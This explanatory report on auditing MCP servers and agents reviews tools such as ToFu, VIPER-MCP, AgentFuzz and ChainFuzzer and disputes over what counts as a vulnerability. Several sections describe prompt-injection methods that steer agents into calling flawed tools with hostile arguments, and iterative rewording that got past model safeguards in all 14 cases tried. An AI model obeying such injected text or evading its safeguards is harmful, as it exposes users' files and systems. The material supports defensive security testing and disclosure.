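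The experiment found 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed. Five were in a server for the publishing system WordPress. The server would connect to any address a caller gave it. The model had selected a check that needs a tracer, but the server was written in JavaScript, so the check could never trigger. Telling the model which language the server uses might prevent this mistake.

At the other extreme, when the researchers ran only the 11 permanent checks, path traversal candidates fell from about 100 to zero. The model's selection is therefore useful, even though the model makes some mistakes.

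### When the description is wrong

An oracle based on a tool's description is reliable only if the description is accurate. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them. They found mismatches in 9.93%. Most often, the description included something that the code didn't do.

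Some mismatches are security flaws, and others are errors in the documentation. If a note-reading tool was always supposed to read the whole disk, the mistake may be the sentence in its description that mentions a workspace. A tester has to look at the rest of the project before deciding whether to fix the code or the description. Vague descriptions cause a different problem, because they set no limit that a tool could break. Shi and colleagues give the example of "process local files".

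A published standard can provide a firmer basis for judging whether a tool behaves correctly. Another paper called *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the one from 2025, tests whether the official Python and TypeScript libraries used by many MCP servers follow the protocol's specification. For example, the specification requires one setting to be a number from 0 to 1, but the Python library accepted 1001. The researchers confirmed 27 errors of this general kind by running automatically generated tests on specific versions of the libraries.

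Accepting 1001 where a protocol requires a value between 0 and 1 clearly breaks the protocol's rule. It's less clear whether this harms anyone, because breaking a protocol rule doesn't necessarily break a security boundary. A standard also doesn't specify the purpose of a particular tool, so it can't replace the description of a workspace.

### Servers that won't run

A direct test needs a working server, and many servers don't work outside their developer's setup. Ananto and colleagues started with 1,404 repositories that contained at least one tool. They could build 482 of them and get a list of tools. ToFu ran a tool in 417 of these, and at least one call succeeded in 273. The study's results therefore describe the 19% of repositories that were easiest to run.

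Even on those 273 servers, each full run exercised only about 1,500 of the 3,405 tools. The researchers report bugs in 10% of all 3,405, so the share among tools that ran is probably above 20%.

Missing accounts are a common obstacle. ToFu called all 123 tools on a server for the content-management system Sitecore, but only one ever succeeded, because the rest failed at the login. ToFu reported no bugs there, but that is almost no evidence that the other 122 tools are free of them.

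Tan and colleagues had similar trouble with 91 popular repositories and completed a basic test of 35. Another 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start properly, and 6 failed or timed out when the scanner called a tool. An audit report should state how many tools returned a normal result at least once. If it gives only the number of servers tested, readers may assume untested tools are safe.

### Testing other people's servers

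A tester running a private copy of a server can read the logs, use dummy data and delete everything afterwards, but some servers can't be copied. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counted 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 3,007 (16%) offered a remote connection but published neither a package nor source code. An outsider can test these only by contacting the live service, where a mistake could affect real users.

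A harmless-looking request can reveal personal data. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 7,973 live servers, of which 41% offered their tools without a login. When they examined a random sample of these, most were demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

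Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts for their main tests, which concerned faults in login systems. When a complete attack would have required taking over a real person's account, they stopped once they had confirmed the faulty condition, then demonstrated the rest in a controlled environment. This gives slightly weaker evidence about the live server but puts no user's account at risk.

#### Padilla's tests of live servers

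For *Exposed by Design* (2026), independent researcher Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and actively tested 414 of them. The tests included attempts at command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to maintainers.

The study had several safeguards:

- It excluded tests that try to overload a server.
- It limited simultaneous connections to three for each address on shared hosting platforms, and to one for servers identified only by an IP address.
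- It contacted only servers that required no login, and did not try to obtain or bypass credentials.
- It did not keep data from the servers.
- It gave maintainers 90 days before publishing details.

These measures reduce the risk, but they aren't a substitute for permission. An owner may have left out the login by mistake, as the company with the customer database did. Sending attack inputs to such a server without asking may also be illegal, depending on the country.

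The tests could also have done damage. Padilla sent injection inputs to every tool that a server exposed, and describes no filter like the one Tan and colleagues use to avoid destructive tools. In ToFu's tests, unexpected inputs caused four servers to disrupt the test machine, and files were deleted. On a live service, such a test could have deleted someone else's files.

In one case, Padilla confirmed an SQL injection by sending an input that made a database search match far more records than it should, and the reply was much larger than normal. Padilla states that nobody read or kept the contents, but the larger reply means the extra records had already left the server. The same test on a private copy would have exposed only dummy records. Padilla's advisories list the affected packages and versions, so private copies of many of the servers were probably available.

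Live testing can also give less certain results. To test for request forgery, Padilla asked a server to fetch an internal address from which cloud computers obtain their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for another address, and Padilla treated the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the credentials service. But a connection that timed out could cause the same delay. If Padilla had tested a private copy, a network log would have shown whether the connection succeeded.

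Others may not be able to check such findings later. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (42%) were gone three days later. Padilla acknowledges that one person did all the manual checking and that the automated tests' false-alarm rate is unknown.

Sun, Liu and colleagues worked in a more cautious order. They first confirmed the faults in the official libraries on their own machines. They then checked two minor faults, both involving badly formed web addresses, on public servers that they describe as authorized. All 32 servers that completed the connection accepted the faulty values. The researchers already knew how the code behaved, so the live test only had to show that the faults were present in real deployments.

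## Testing whether a flaw can be reached through the model

In a direct test of the note-reading tool, the tester types the suspect file name. In ordinary use, the model generates the file name, and an attacker can only supply text for the model to read. In a model-mediated test, the tester gives an agent such text and checks whether the agent calls the vulnerable tool with a harmful argument.

### Three conditions

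The attack works only if all of these happen:

- Choice of tool: the model calls the vulnerable tool, rather than a similar one or none.
- Survival of the argument: the harmful value reaches the tool in a form that still triggers the flaw. Models often correct or drop values that look odd.
- Effect at the sink: the tool's code carries the value to the dangerous operation, which then does something it shouldn't.

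The chance of success is the product of three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(success) = P(tool) × P(argument | tool) × P(effect | argument)

Suppose a tester runs 20 trials on the note-reading tool, with a marker file outside the workspace, and gets these results:

| Stage | Trials | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the hostile text | 20 | |
| Agent calls the note-reading tool | 16 | 80% |
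| The suspect file name arrives intact | 4 | 25% |
| The tool opens the marker file | 4 | 100% |

The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, but the tool failed every time the name reached it, so all the protection came from the model. A different model could change that rate even if the tool stayed the same.

A test also has to specify how the attacker's text reaches the model. According to *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, indirect prompt injection requires the tool that fetches the text to pass on enough of the wording for it to work as an instruction. For example, a weather tool that returns only a temperature can't pass on an instruction.

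Some tests give the attack to the agent as a user's request. The result applies directly to an agent that strangers can use through a website. On a personal computer, the user is normally the owner, so the tester still has to show that text from a stranger could have the same effect.

It can be hard to trace whether an argument survives the model. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that a model may paraphrase hostile text or store it in memory until a later session. The text can also change which tool the model calls without any of its words appearing in the call. Their auditing program, NeuroTaint, handles the last case by asking a model whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the suspect text.

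As a control, a tester can have the agent read a harmless page. If the agent still opens the marker file, the hostile text wasn't the cause.

### How VIPER-MCP looks for a route

VIPER-MCP, which had the fewest errors in the comparison on 260 servers, tries to trigger command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal through an agent. Sun and colleagues exclude tools meant to perform the dangerous action, such as one that runs commands.

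#### Matching alerts to tools

The first pass uses CodeQL to trace tool arguments to any of 367 kinds of sink. The alerts give a file and a line, but not the tool that an agent would have to call. One server in the study had 16 tools with overlapping purposes, so a wrong guess could waste many trials.

A second pass lists every function in the program with its first and last lines, then finds the smallest function containing each alert's source. It also repeats the taint analysis to confirm the flow and record the functions at both ends. This links each alert to one or more candidate tools, and VIPER-MCP tests every candidate.

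The first pass also determines which sinks to monitor. VIPER-MCP attaches recording code to those functions when the server starts, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account to check whether a test value reached them.

#### Scoring and revising the trials

For each candidate, a model writes four differently worded requests. VIPER-MCP gives them to an agent connected to the server and records the tools called, the arguments and any sinks reached. It keeps the best request in a pool.

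In each later round, VIPER-MCP picks a request from the pool and revises it according to how it failed. If the agent called the wrong tool, the revision changes how the request describes the task. If it called the right tool but the value didn't reach the sink, the revision changes the value. VIPER-MCP tries four versions of the revision and keeps the best.

The score of a request χ determines how likely the system is to pick it:

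F(χ) = S_str(χ) + S_par(χ) − ρ_χ − κ_χ

- S_str, the structure score, runs from 0 to 10 and measures how close the agent came to calling the intended tool.
- S_par, the parameter score, also runs from 0 to 10 and measures how far the test value got towards the sink.
- ρ is a penalty that grows by 0.5 each time the system picks this request.
- κ is a penalty that grows by 0.5 each time the system picks any request aimed at the same candidate.

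A request therefore loses one point each time the system picks it. Suppose request A earned 10 + 3 points and has lost 5 in penalties, so its score is 8. Request B, for a different candidate, earned 4 + 3 and has no penalties, so its score is 7. The system picks a request at random, weighting each by its score minus the lowest score in the pool, plus 1. If A and B are the only requests, their weights are 2 and 1, so A has a two-thirds chance. If the system picks A twice more without improving on it, A's score falls to 6 and B becomes the more likely choice.

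A language model assigns the two main scores from the logs, so the scores guide the search but aren't proof. Another model classifies each trial as a success or failure. A trial normally counts as a success if the test value reaches the dangerous function, even if a missing file or a timeout then prevents any harm. For the large scan, however, Sun and colleagues required an observable effect.

In one example, the search took eight rounds. The agent called the right tool, which ran Git commands, in the first round, but it filled in an ordinary file path. In later rounds it rewrote the test value into something harmless. The value did not reach the sink intact until the seventh round, and a visible effect followed in the eighth. A tester who had stopped after three rounds might have called the flaw unreachable.

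#### The scan of 39,884 repositories

The 106 flaws that VIPER-MCP confirmed in this scan had received 67 CVE identifiers when Sun and colleagues published. In a random sample of 500 servers, a full run took an average of 926 seconds per server. Static analysis took 83 seconds, and trials with the agent took most of the rest. At this rate, one machine would need about 14 months to test the whole collection.

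If a repository is not among the scan's confirmed cases, that is only weak evidence that its code is safe. Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on the 273 servers they had used to test ToFu. Its static stage flagged 48 servers and its agent stage confirmed flaws in 11, although some of those flaws may be intended behaviour. Of the 37 servers that were flagged but not confirmed, 29 had at least one bug that ToFu had found and the researchers had verified, though those bugs may differ from the ones VIPER-MCP was trying to reach.

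#### Tests with parts removed

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the system, one at a time, and ran each version on their 130 servers with known flaws.

| Version | Servers with a flaw triggered |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 120 |
| Without the pass that matches alerts to tools | 85 |
| With requests picked at random instead of by score | 77 |
| With one general method of revision instead of two | 86 |

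The researchers call the third version "without prompt evolution", but it still revised its requests. The drop from 120 to 77 therefore measures how much the scores helped, and the effect of revision remains unknown.

All three drops are probably too large, because the complete system had first found the flaws in more than half of these servers. Still, they are big enough that each part very likely helps.

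### Testing complete agents

VIPER-MCP uses its own agent to test one server at a time. Other systems test complete agents, including the code that interprets the model's output.

#### AgentFuzz

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFuzz, which starts from each dangerous operation and works backwards to the functions that lead to it. Names such as "calculator" suggest what a component does, so a model can use them to write a request that should make the agent call that component.

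AgentFuzz runs the request and gives it a score:

F = 0.5 S + 0.5 / x − P

S is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the ones AgentFuzz was meant to reach. x is the number of steps between the nearest function that ran and the sink. P penalizes picking the same request or target repeatedly. The two weights are equal, but 1/x is at most 1 when the sink is at least one step away, so S has far more influence. If a condition in the code blocks the test value, AgentFuzz can calculate a value that satisfies it and put that value into the request.

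Liu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services and found 34 flaws in 14 of them. They reported 23 CVE identifiers, although one passage in the paper gives 27. With revision turned off, AgentFuzz still found 25 of the 34 flaws using only its initial requests.

AgentFuzz's stated recall of 97% is too high because the list of known flaws consisted almost entirely of its own findings. A better estimate comes from a hand check of 83 dangerous operations that AgentFuzz had not reported, one of which was vulnerable. If that rate held for all 794 unreported operations, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws and its recall was nearer 78%. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single vulnerable operation.

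#### ChainFuzzer

Some attacks need the agent to use several tools. For example, an agent might search for a software fix, download it, save it to a file and run the file. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they can make the agent run code written by a stranger.

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, look for such sequences in four steps:

1. Find tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous operation.
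2. Work backwards to tools that could feed them, either directly or through something saved, such as a file or a database record.
3. Write a request that makes the agent follow the sequence, and repair it until the agent does so in five consecutive runs.
4. Insert a test value and check whether it reaches the dangerous operation. For some types of flaw, the system also looks for an effect.

| | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer |
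|---|---|---|
| Agents tested | 20 | 20 |
| Attacker's text | A user's request | A user's request or outside content |
| Model in the tested agents | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
| Confirmed flaws | 34 in 14 agents | 365 in 19 agents |
| Flaws that need several tools | Not counted separately | 302 |

Thirteen agents were in both studies, so differences in software probably aren't the main reason for the gap. ChainFuzzer's count includes sequences that AgentFuzz was not designed to find. When Wu and colleagues turned off ChainFuzzer's search for sequences, its count fell from 365 to 63.

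The 365 findings represent fewer than 365 separate mistakes in the code. Each finding ends in one of 199 tools, so many must share a tool, and one fix could remove several. Some findings may be intended behaviour, because ChainFuzzer's rule for choosing dangerous tools doesn't exclude tools that are meant to run code. Such a sequence may still be harmful, but the remedy might be an approval step or a sandbox rather than a repair to the tool.

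Only 140 of the findings (38%) began with outside content, such as a web page. The other 225 began with a malicious user's request. The first group is more relevant to an agent running on someone's own computer.

Researchers have since adapted the method to other kinds of harm. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a system for finding requests that make an agent use excessive resources. The system found 36 flaws of this kind in 16 of 20 agents.

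### What repeated trials can show

Testing a tool directly usually gives the same result each time, but an agent given the same text again may choose a different tool or argument. One trial is therefore weak evidence of how often an attack would work.

The results also depend on the choice of models. Sun and colleagues repeated their test on the 130 flawed servers with 25 pairings of five models, using one model to write and judge the requests and the other to act as the agent. VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on between 0 and 88 servers, depending on the pairing. Most of the variation came from the model that wrote the requests, while changing only the agent's model made a difference of at most ten servers. When one particular model wrote the requests, the count was between 0 and 2 because it usually refused to write them, so a count of 0 in those tests is not evidence that the servers are safe.

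Wu and colleagues measured how often a first attempt fails even when the flaw is real. They took 100 flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed and tried an unrevised test value five times on each. It worked in 18.2% of trials. Revised values worked in 88.6%, but the comparison favours revision because revision had helped to confirm many of the flaws.

#### Zero successes in 20 trials

Suppose a tester runs the same attack on the same agent 20 times and it never works. The calculation is the same as for VIPER-MCP's zero false alarms. If the true success rate is p, and each trial is independent, the chance of this result is:

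(1 − p)²⁰

For a true rate of 5%, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the result would be quite ordinary. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level, set the chance equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At 95% confidence, zero successes in 20 trials rule out success rates above about 14%, but not a rate of 5% or 10%. An attacker with a 5% success rate who could try 100 times would have about a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). To rule out rates above 1%, the tester would need 299 trials without a success.

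Even then, the limit applies only to the text, model and settings tested. An attacker can reword the text after each failure, as VIPER-MCP does, and the limit does not cover untested wording.

A measured success rate also has a margin of error. In the earlier example, 4 successes in 20 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. ChainFuzzer requires five successful runs in a row, which rules out success rates below about 55%, so a request that passes might still fail quite often. But one success with a proper control is enough to show that the attack is possible.

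#### What to report

A report of a model-mediated test should state the exact model version and settings, especially temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Liu and colleagues set it to 0 for consistency, while the agent in VIPER-MCP ran at 0.7. A low temperature makes a test easier to repeat, but the result may not apply to a product that uses a higher one.

The system prompt and the list of connected tools also belong in the report, because both affect which tool the model calls. The report should also include the number of trials and successes, counting trials of abandoned versions of the attack. Someone who revises an attack 50 times and reports only the final version's success rate makes the attack seem easier to find than it was.

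Logs of failed trials are worth keeping because a maintainer can see from the sequence of tool calls where each trial stopped. If the model never called the vulnerable tool, the trial did not test that tool's code. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the sequence of tool calls to guide its tests, because an agent can run much the same framework code while doing very different things.

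### Whether a finding needs a demonstration through the model

Security researchers disagree about whether an auditor should have to show that an agent can trigger a flaw that a direct test has already confirmed, such as the note-reading tool opening files outside its workspace.

One reason to require this test is that an outsider can often exploit a flaw in a server on the user's own computer only by sending text that attacks it through the model. A successful demonstration shows that this is possible, and gives maintainers with many reports a reason to deal with this one first. Sun and colleagues take this view, and argue that static analysis alone can't confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

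Ananto and colleagues, by contrast, leave the question of how an attacker reaches the tool to separate work. The tool needs the same fix, a check that the file is inside the workspace, whether or not anyone demonstrates an attack through the model. Requiring a demonstration also makes the outcome depend on the tester's skill and the current model, and it takes more model calls. By Ananto and colleagues' count, VIPER-MCP needed about 40,000 calls for their 273 servers, while ToFu calls a model only twice per tool.

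Much of the disagreement is about whether a model's caution counts as a defence. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) proposes adding security guidance to the tool descriptions that the model reads, partly because code fixes are costly and often take a long time to arrive. This could reduce risk while users wait for a fix, but only if the model follows the guidance. Wu and colleagues recommend putting checks in the tools and at the dangerous operations instead.

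Liu and colleagues' results support them. AgentFuzz had confirmed its 34 flaws with harmless test values, which a model is unlikely to block. When the researchers switched to harmful values, the model's safeguards made the attack harder in 14 cases, but the researchers got past them in all 14.

The case for fixing a tool before anyone shows that its flaw can be reached through a model is stronger than the case for waiting. If a tool breaks a limit set in its own documentation, a direct test is enough to justify a repair, and failed attempts to reach the flaw through one model are a poor reason to leave it unfixed. An auditor who claims that a stranger's web page can read a user's files is making a larger claim and should have to show at least one run in which that happened.

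## Deciding whether a finding is real

A finding counts as a vulnerability only if the suspected effect occurs when the software runs and crosses a boundary the software is meant to enforce. Auditors can settle the first condition by experiment. The second depends on what the developers promised, and researchers and maintainers often disagree about it.

### Levels of evidence

The table gives five levels of evidence for the hypothetical note-reading tool, which should open files in only one folder.

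| Level | What the auditor has | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matched | A rule flags the line that opens a file | The file name may be fixed in the code |
| Path traced | An analysis links the tool's argument to that line | A check that the scanner doesn't recognise may stop hostile names |
| Sink reached | A hostile name arrives at that line in a running server | The operating system may refuse to open the file |
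| Effect observed | The tool returns the random string from the marker file | The test machine may have an unusual setup |
| Effect reproduced | Another person gets the same result from written steps | The tool may be meant to open the file |

Alerts at the first level often concern a different problem from the one the auditor is looking for. When Ananto and colleagues ran other scanners on the 273 servers they had used to test ToFu, CodeQL raised 59 alerts on a Google Workspace server. Most of the rules behind such alerts flagged problems unrelated to tool arguments, such as disabled certificate checks and the logging of variables with sensitive names.

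For VIPER-MCP, reaching the sink is usually enough to count a finding as real. When no effect follows, whether that is enough depends on the reason. A real server might have the file that the test machine lacked. But if the server's account had no permission to read the file, a real installation might be just as safe.

A tool's reply can also hide an effect. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that when an application gives MCP's official libraries a command that doesn't start an MCP server, the libraries run the command and then return an error. A tester who read only the error message would conclude that the command hadn't run.

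The last level requires someone else to repeat the test. Lusk's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* describes reproducing every finding at least three times and building a proof of concept that the maintainers could run. Three runs on one machine guard against a chance result, but if the tester had left a debugging option on, all three would repeat that mistake. A maintainer starting from a fresh installation would notice it.

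Testing can't settle every finding. Claude Sonnet 5, which Ananto and colleagues used as a reviewer, flagged seven tools on the Sitecore server, where ToFu could not get past the login. Two of them appeared to fetch any address that a caller supplied. Nobody can confirm or reject these alerts without a working Sitecore account, so an accurate report would list them as unconfirmed. ToFu also isn't built to trigger flaws that don't show up in a single call, such as race conditions or loose rules about which websites may contact the server. Roughly a fifth of the servers that only static tools flagged had problems of this kind.

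### Whether the effect crosses a boundary

A useful test is whether the attack lets the attacker do anything they weren't already allowed to do. If it doesn't, the behaviour is intended, however alarming the demonstration looks. Reviewers rejected some of the alerts in Trend Micro's sweep because the server already allowed the action.

One server in Ananto and colleagues' study runs AppleScript, Apple's language for automating a Mac. VIPER-MCP's agent used the server's main tool to read a system file, and VIPER-MCP's judge classified this as an exploit. The agent did read the file, but this crossed no security boundary, because the tool is meant to run any script the caller gives it and every caller could already read that file.

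By contrast, a suspected flaw in a server for Directus, a content-management system, clearly crossed a boundary but at first failed the test of evidence. VIPER-MCP's static stage traced a path from a tool's argument to a function that contacts web addresses. An outsider who can use that path to reach an internal address gets access to a system that should be closed to them. However, the agent called the tool with an ordinary public address, and VIPER-MCP confirmed nothing. ToFu later sent hostile addresses straight to the tool and found server-side request forgery.

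### Four confirmed exploits that another team rejected

In the same comparison, VIPER-MCP confirmed exploits on 11 servers. ToFu also reported bugs on seven of those. ToFu reported nothing on the other four, where VIPER-MCP had exploited tools that run code or commands for their callers. One tool runs AppleScript, one runs shortcuts, and two run Python.

Sun and colleagues would not count these either, because their rules exclude such tools. But VIPER-MCP's judge rates how far an attack got, and a tool that runs any code will let an attack succeed completely. The published design has no separate step for checking what a tool is for. Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP themselves, so the four results are the program's output, without review by its makers. Sun and colleagues may have removed similar cases from their own 106 findings by hand.

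ToFu called the AppleScript tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because none of the checks its model had selected treated a script as hostile. It was less successful with a tool that runs Python. The model selected 27 checks for that tool, more than for any other, and ToFu reported a candidate bug in all three runs, even though the tool is meant to run code. Ananto and colleagues removed such cases when they read each server's code to learn its purpose. Neither program can yet be relied on to decide which behaviour is intended.

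Judging by what the servers' tools are for, Ananto and colleagues were right to reject four of VIPER-MCP's 11 confirmed results on these servers. If those four are false alarms, at most 7 of the 11 (64%) were real flaws. That is well short of VIPER-MCP's perfect score on 130 sound servers, though that test may have included few tools of this kind.

A tool designed to do something risky can still have a security flaw. A tool that runs Python in a sandbox has a flaw if the code can escape, and one that is documented to ask the user before acting has a flaw if it doesn't ask. Even findings on which the two systems agree need to be checked against the tool's documentation. One is a command injection in a server called mcp-server-commands. The name suggests that the server is meant to run commands, so the finding is valid only if the injected command did something that the documentation rules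 out.

### How maintainers draw the line

Maintainers often publish a scope policy that lists which kinds of report they will and won't treat as vulnerabilities. The policy for LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to collections of documents, excludes prompt injection.

Lusk had evidence that would have fallen under this exclusion. He put one document with hidden instructions into a collection of harmless ones and measured how often it led an agent to pick the wrong tool. When LlamaIndex passed the raw text to the agent, explicit instructions misdirected it in 50% to 83% of cases, but the document had no measurable effect when another component summarised the text first. Lusk didn't file a report and considers the exclusion reasonable.

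There is a good argument for the policy. Almost any agent that reads outside text can be misled to some degree, and a framework's maintainers can't repair the model. If they accepted every demonstration of this, they would accumulate many reports they couldn't fix. The exclusion should still be narrow, and shouldn't cover a faulty tool just because hostile text triggered the fault. Lusk's result also matters to developers, who can choose the safer of the two components even though neither has a vulnerability.

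The maintainers of LangGraph closed one of Lusk's reports as "by design". Lusk disagreed at first but came to understand their reasoning, and now regards "by design" as a legitimate answer when the behaviour is documented. Users can't plan around a danger that the maintainers first explain in reply to a report, so anyone judging such a reply can check whether the documentation already covered the behaviour when the auditor reported it.

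Under the Model Context Protocol's policy, the maintainers accept reports of problems such as injection flaws, login bypasses, stolen sessions, leaked tokens and sandbox escapes if the cause is in the specification or the official libraries. They don't defend a client and a local server against each other, because a malicious server can already run code once the client starts it, and a malicious client already controls the server's process. If one can only crash or overload the other, the maintainers want an ordinary bug report. The same fault is in scope if an attacker can reach it over a network.

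### The dispute over commands launched through MCP

A client can connect to a local server through "stdio", short for standard input and output. The client starts the server as a program on the same computer and exchanges text with it. To do this, the official libraries need a command, and they run whichever one the application supplies. These two calls look similar but have very different consequences:

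```python
# The developer chooses the program
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["notes_server.py"])

# Whoever fills in a form chooses the program
StdioServerParameters(command=form["command"], args=form["arguments"])
```

If a public website contains the second call, anyone who can submit the form can run commands on the computer behind it. The security company OX Security found this fault in many products and argued in April 2026 that the root cause was in the libraries.

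#### The researchers' case

The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, which lets users add their own MCP servers. They traced it through a LangChain adapter to the official MCP code, which passes a command to the operating system without checking it or warning the developer. They then ran commands on six live platforms.

Many developers had independently made the same mistake, and the researchers took this as a sign that the libraries make it likely. They told ITPro (*AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*) that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix the problem. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, agreed with the researchers in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*.

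OX Security proposed that developers list the permitted commands in advance, so that users could only pick from the list. Alternatively, it suggested a setting that developers would have to switch on before the library would run arbitrary commands. Changing the official libraries could protect many products at once.

#### The maintainers' case

Anthropic and LangChain both called the behaviour expected. The function is meant to start programs, and the library has no way to check whether a command came from the developer or a stranger. Python's own `subprocess.run` works the same way, and few people would call Python vulnerable because a website passes a visitor's text to that function.

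OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports Anthropic's position that the design is a secure default and that developers are responsible for sanitizing their input. The maintainers don't deny the danger. According to Cantina, another security firm, MCP's own guidance warns that setting up a local server risks arbitrary code execution, and calls for the user's explicit consent and a sandbox.

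OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 13 projects that turned down its reports, including Cursor, Claude Code and NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit. Some maintainers replied that their product is supposed to let users run code. Others said they only provide the connection, or a sandbox contains the damage. OX's researchers accept that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but point out that an attacker could still mine cryptocurrency on the provider's machines.

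#### Where the boundary lies

Both sides describe the function correctly. Whether a use of it is a vulnerability depends on who chooses the command and whose computer runs it.

| Who chooses the command | Where it runs | Does it cross a boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer's computer | No |
| A user | The user's own computer | No |
| A stranger with access to a web form | Someone else's server | Yes, unless the service offers this on purpose and isolates it |
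| A hostile web page, through an agent, without approval | The user's computer | Yes |
| A hostile web page, through an agent, after the user approves an edit | The user's computer | Disputed |

Most of the products in the advisory are in the third row. The clearest cases are DocsGPT and Letta. Their web pages offered only remote connections, but their servers accepted a local command if someone altered the request, so an outsider could use a feature the developers had chosen not to offer.

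The fourth row covers Windsurf, a coding tool. A web page could make its agent add a server to the configuration file, and Windsurf then ran that server's command without asking the user. It was the only coding tool to receive a CVE identifier as a result of OX Security's findings. The other coding tools ask the user to approve the edit, and Anthropic cited this approval step when it told OX Security that the report was not valid.

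User approval doesn't protect the web applications, where a stranger submits the command and nobody approves it. It also offers limited protection in coding tools because, according to OX Security, a user may approve the edit without knowing what it contains. Someone who agrees to change a settings file hasn't knowingly agreed to start a program, so approval should count as a security boundary only if the tool shows the command.

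The maintainers have the better argument about the library itself, because most programs that use it hard-code the command and are not exposed. The researchers still have a good case for a safer design, although some of their proposals would help more than others. A setting that permits arbitrary commands would warn developers, but anyone who wanted a form for adding servers would switch it on. A list of approved commands can also fail. Flowise and Upsonic both had one, and the researchers got around it because some approved programs can start other programs. A list would also need to specify each command's arguments.

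OX Security now sells detection for this pattern, which gives it a reason to describe the problem broadly. But its findings about individual products don't depend on who is right about the library, and several maintainers have fixed their code. Upsonic's maintainers added a warning instead.

### What became of Lusk's 18 advisories

| Outcome | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Accepted and patched | 6 |
| Closed as by design or disputed | 2 |
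| Still within the disclosure period | 7 |
| Not explained | 3 |
| Total filed | 18 |

Lusk's table has no row for the last three advisories. They may have been duplicates, withdrawn reports or reports that got no reply. Lusk says some findings turned out to be documented behaviour, but doesn't say whether any of those had already become advisories. The table also lists the two frameworks in which he found nothing, but those rows aren't advisories, so they can't explain the three missing ones.

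Maintainers accepted six of the eight advisories with a known decision, or 75%. The other ten have no published decision, so the rate for all 18 could be anywhere from 33%, if maintainers reject all ten, to 89%, if they accept them all. Easy cases may also get decisions sooner, which would make the 75% unrepresentative. OpenClaw's maintainers patched three of the findings within hours.

### Duplicates and counting units

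Two reports are duplicates if they describe the same flaw. A practical test is whether one change to the code would fix both. Even without duplicates, the total depends on whether the audit counts bugs, affected tools or affected servers. ToFu's 253 confirmed bugs affected 343 tools on 118 servers. There are more tools than bugs because several tools can share a faulty function.

Similar flaws in separate products count as separate findings, because each product needs its own fix. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations each fixed a server-side request forgery flaw in their MCP servers.

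The stdio dispute shows how far the choice of unit can change a headline. All these figures come from OX Security's publications:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Root causes, in OX Security's view | 1 |
| Groups of attacks | 4 |
| Live platforms on which the researchers ran commands | 6 |
| CVE identifiers in the advisory's main list | 12 |
| Products in that list | 17 |
| Reports to maintainers | More than 30 |
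| Publicly accessible servers | More than 7,000 |
| Vulnerable installations | Up to 200,000 |
| Downloads | More than 150 million |

The maintainers would reject the first row and call these separate mistakes in separate applications. The last row is a weak measure of risk, because one computer can download a package many times and most uses of a library may be safe. The count of six live platforms is the most reliable figure, since the researchers observed the effect on each.

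Even a count of identifiers needs checking. OX Security's announcement lists ten CVEs in a table, but Bisheng and Jaaz share an identifier, so only nine are distinct. The advisory gives Jaaz its own identifier and also lists five earlier CVEs from other researchers, who had reported the same underlying problem in products such as LibreChat and MCP Inspector. The idea was therefore not entirely new, but most of the affected products had not been reported before. Whether OX Security's work is partly a duplicate depends on whether findings are counted by underlying problem or by product.

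Headlines can also be unclear about which product has the flaw. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, describes dozens of flaws found by the firm Alt Security. The flaws were in other organisations' software built around MCP, and the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's systems. Five are public and have fixes, but outsiders can't yet check the dozens that the firm reported privately.

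#### The "disputed" label

The label "disputed" on a published CVE record means that someone, often the maintainer, disagrees that the record describes a vulnerability. The identifier remains valid, and the label doesn't indicate who is right. A maintainer might be unable to reproduce the effect, or might reproduce it and consider it intended. Readers should therefore look for the stated reason before ignoring the record or counting it as a confirmed flaw. If a record is labelled "rejected", the CVE Program has withdrawn its identifier, for example after finding that another identifier referred to the same flaw.

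### Scoring a flaw in an agent platform

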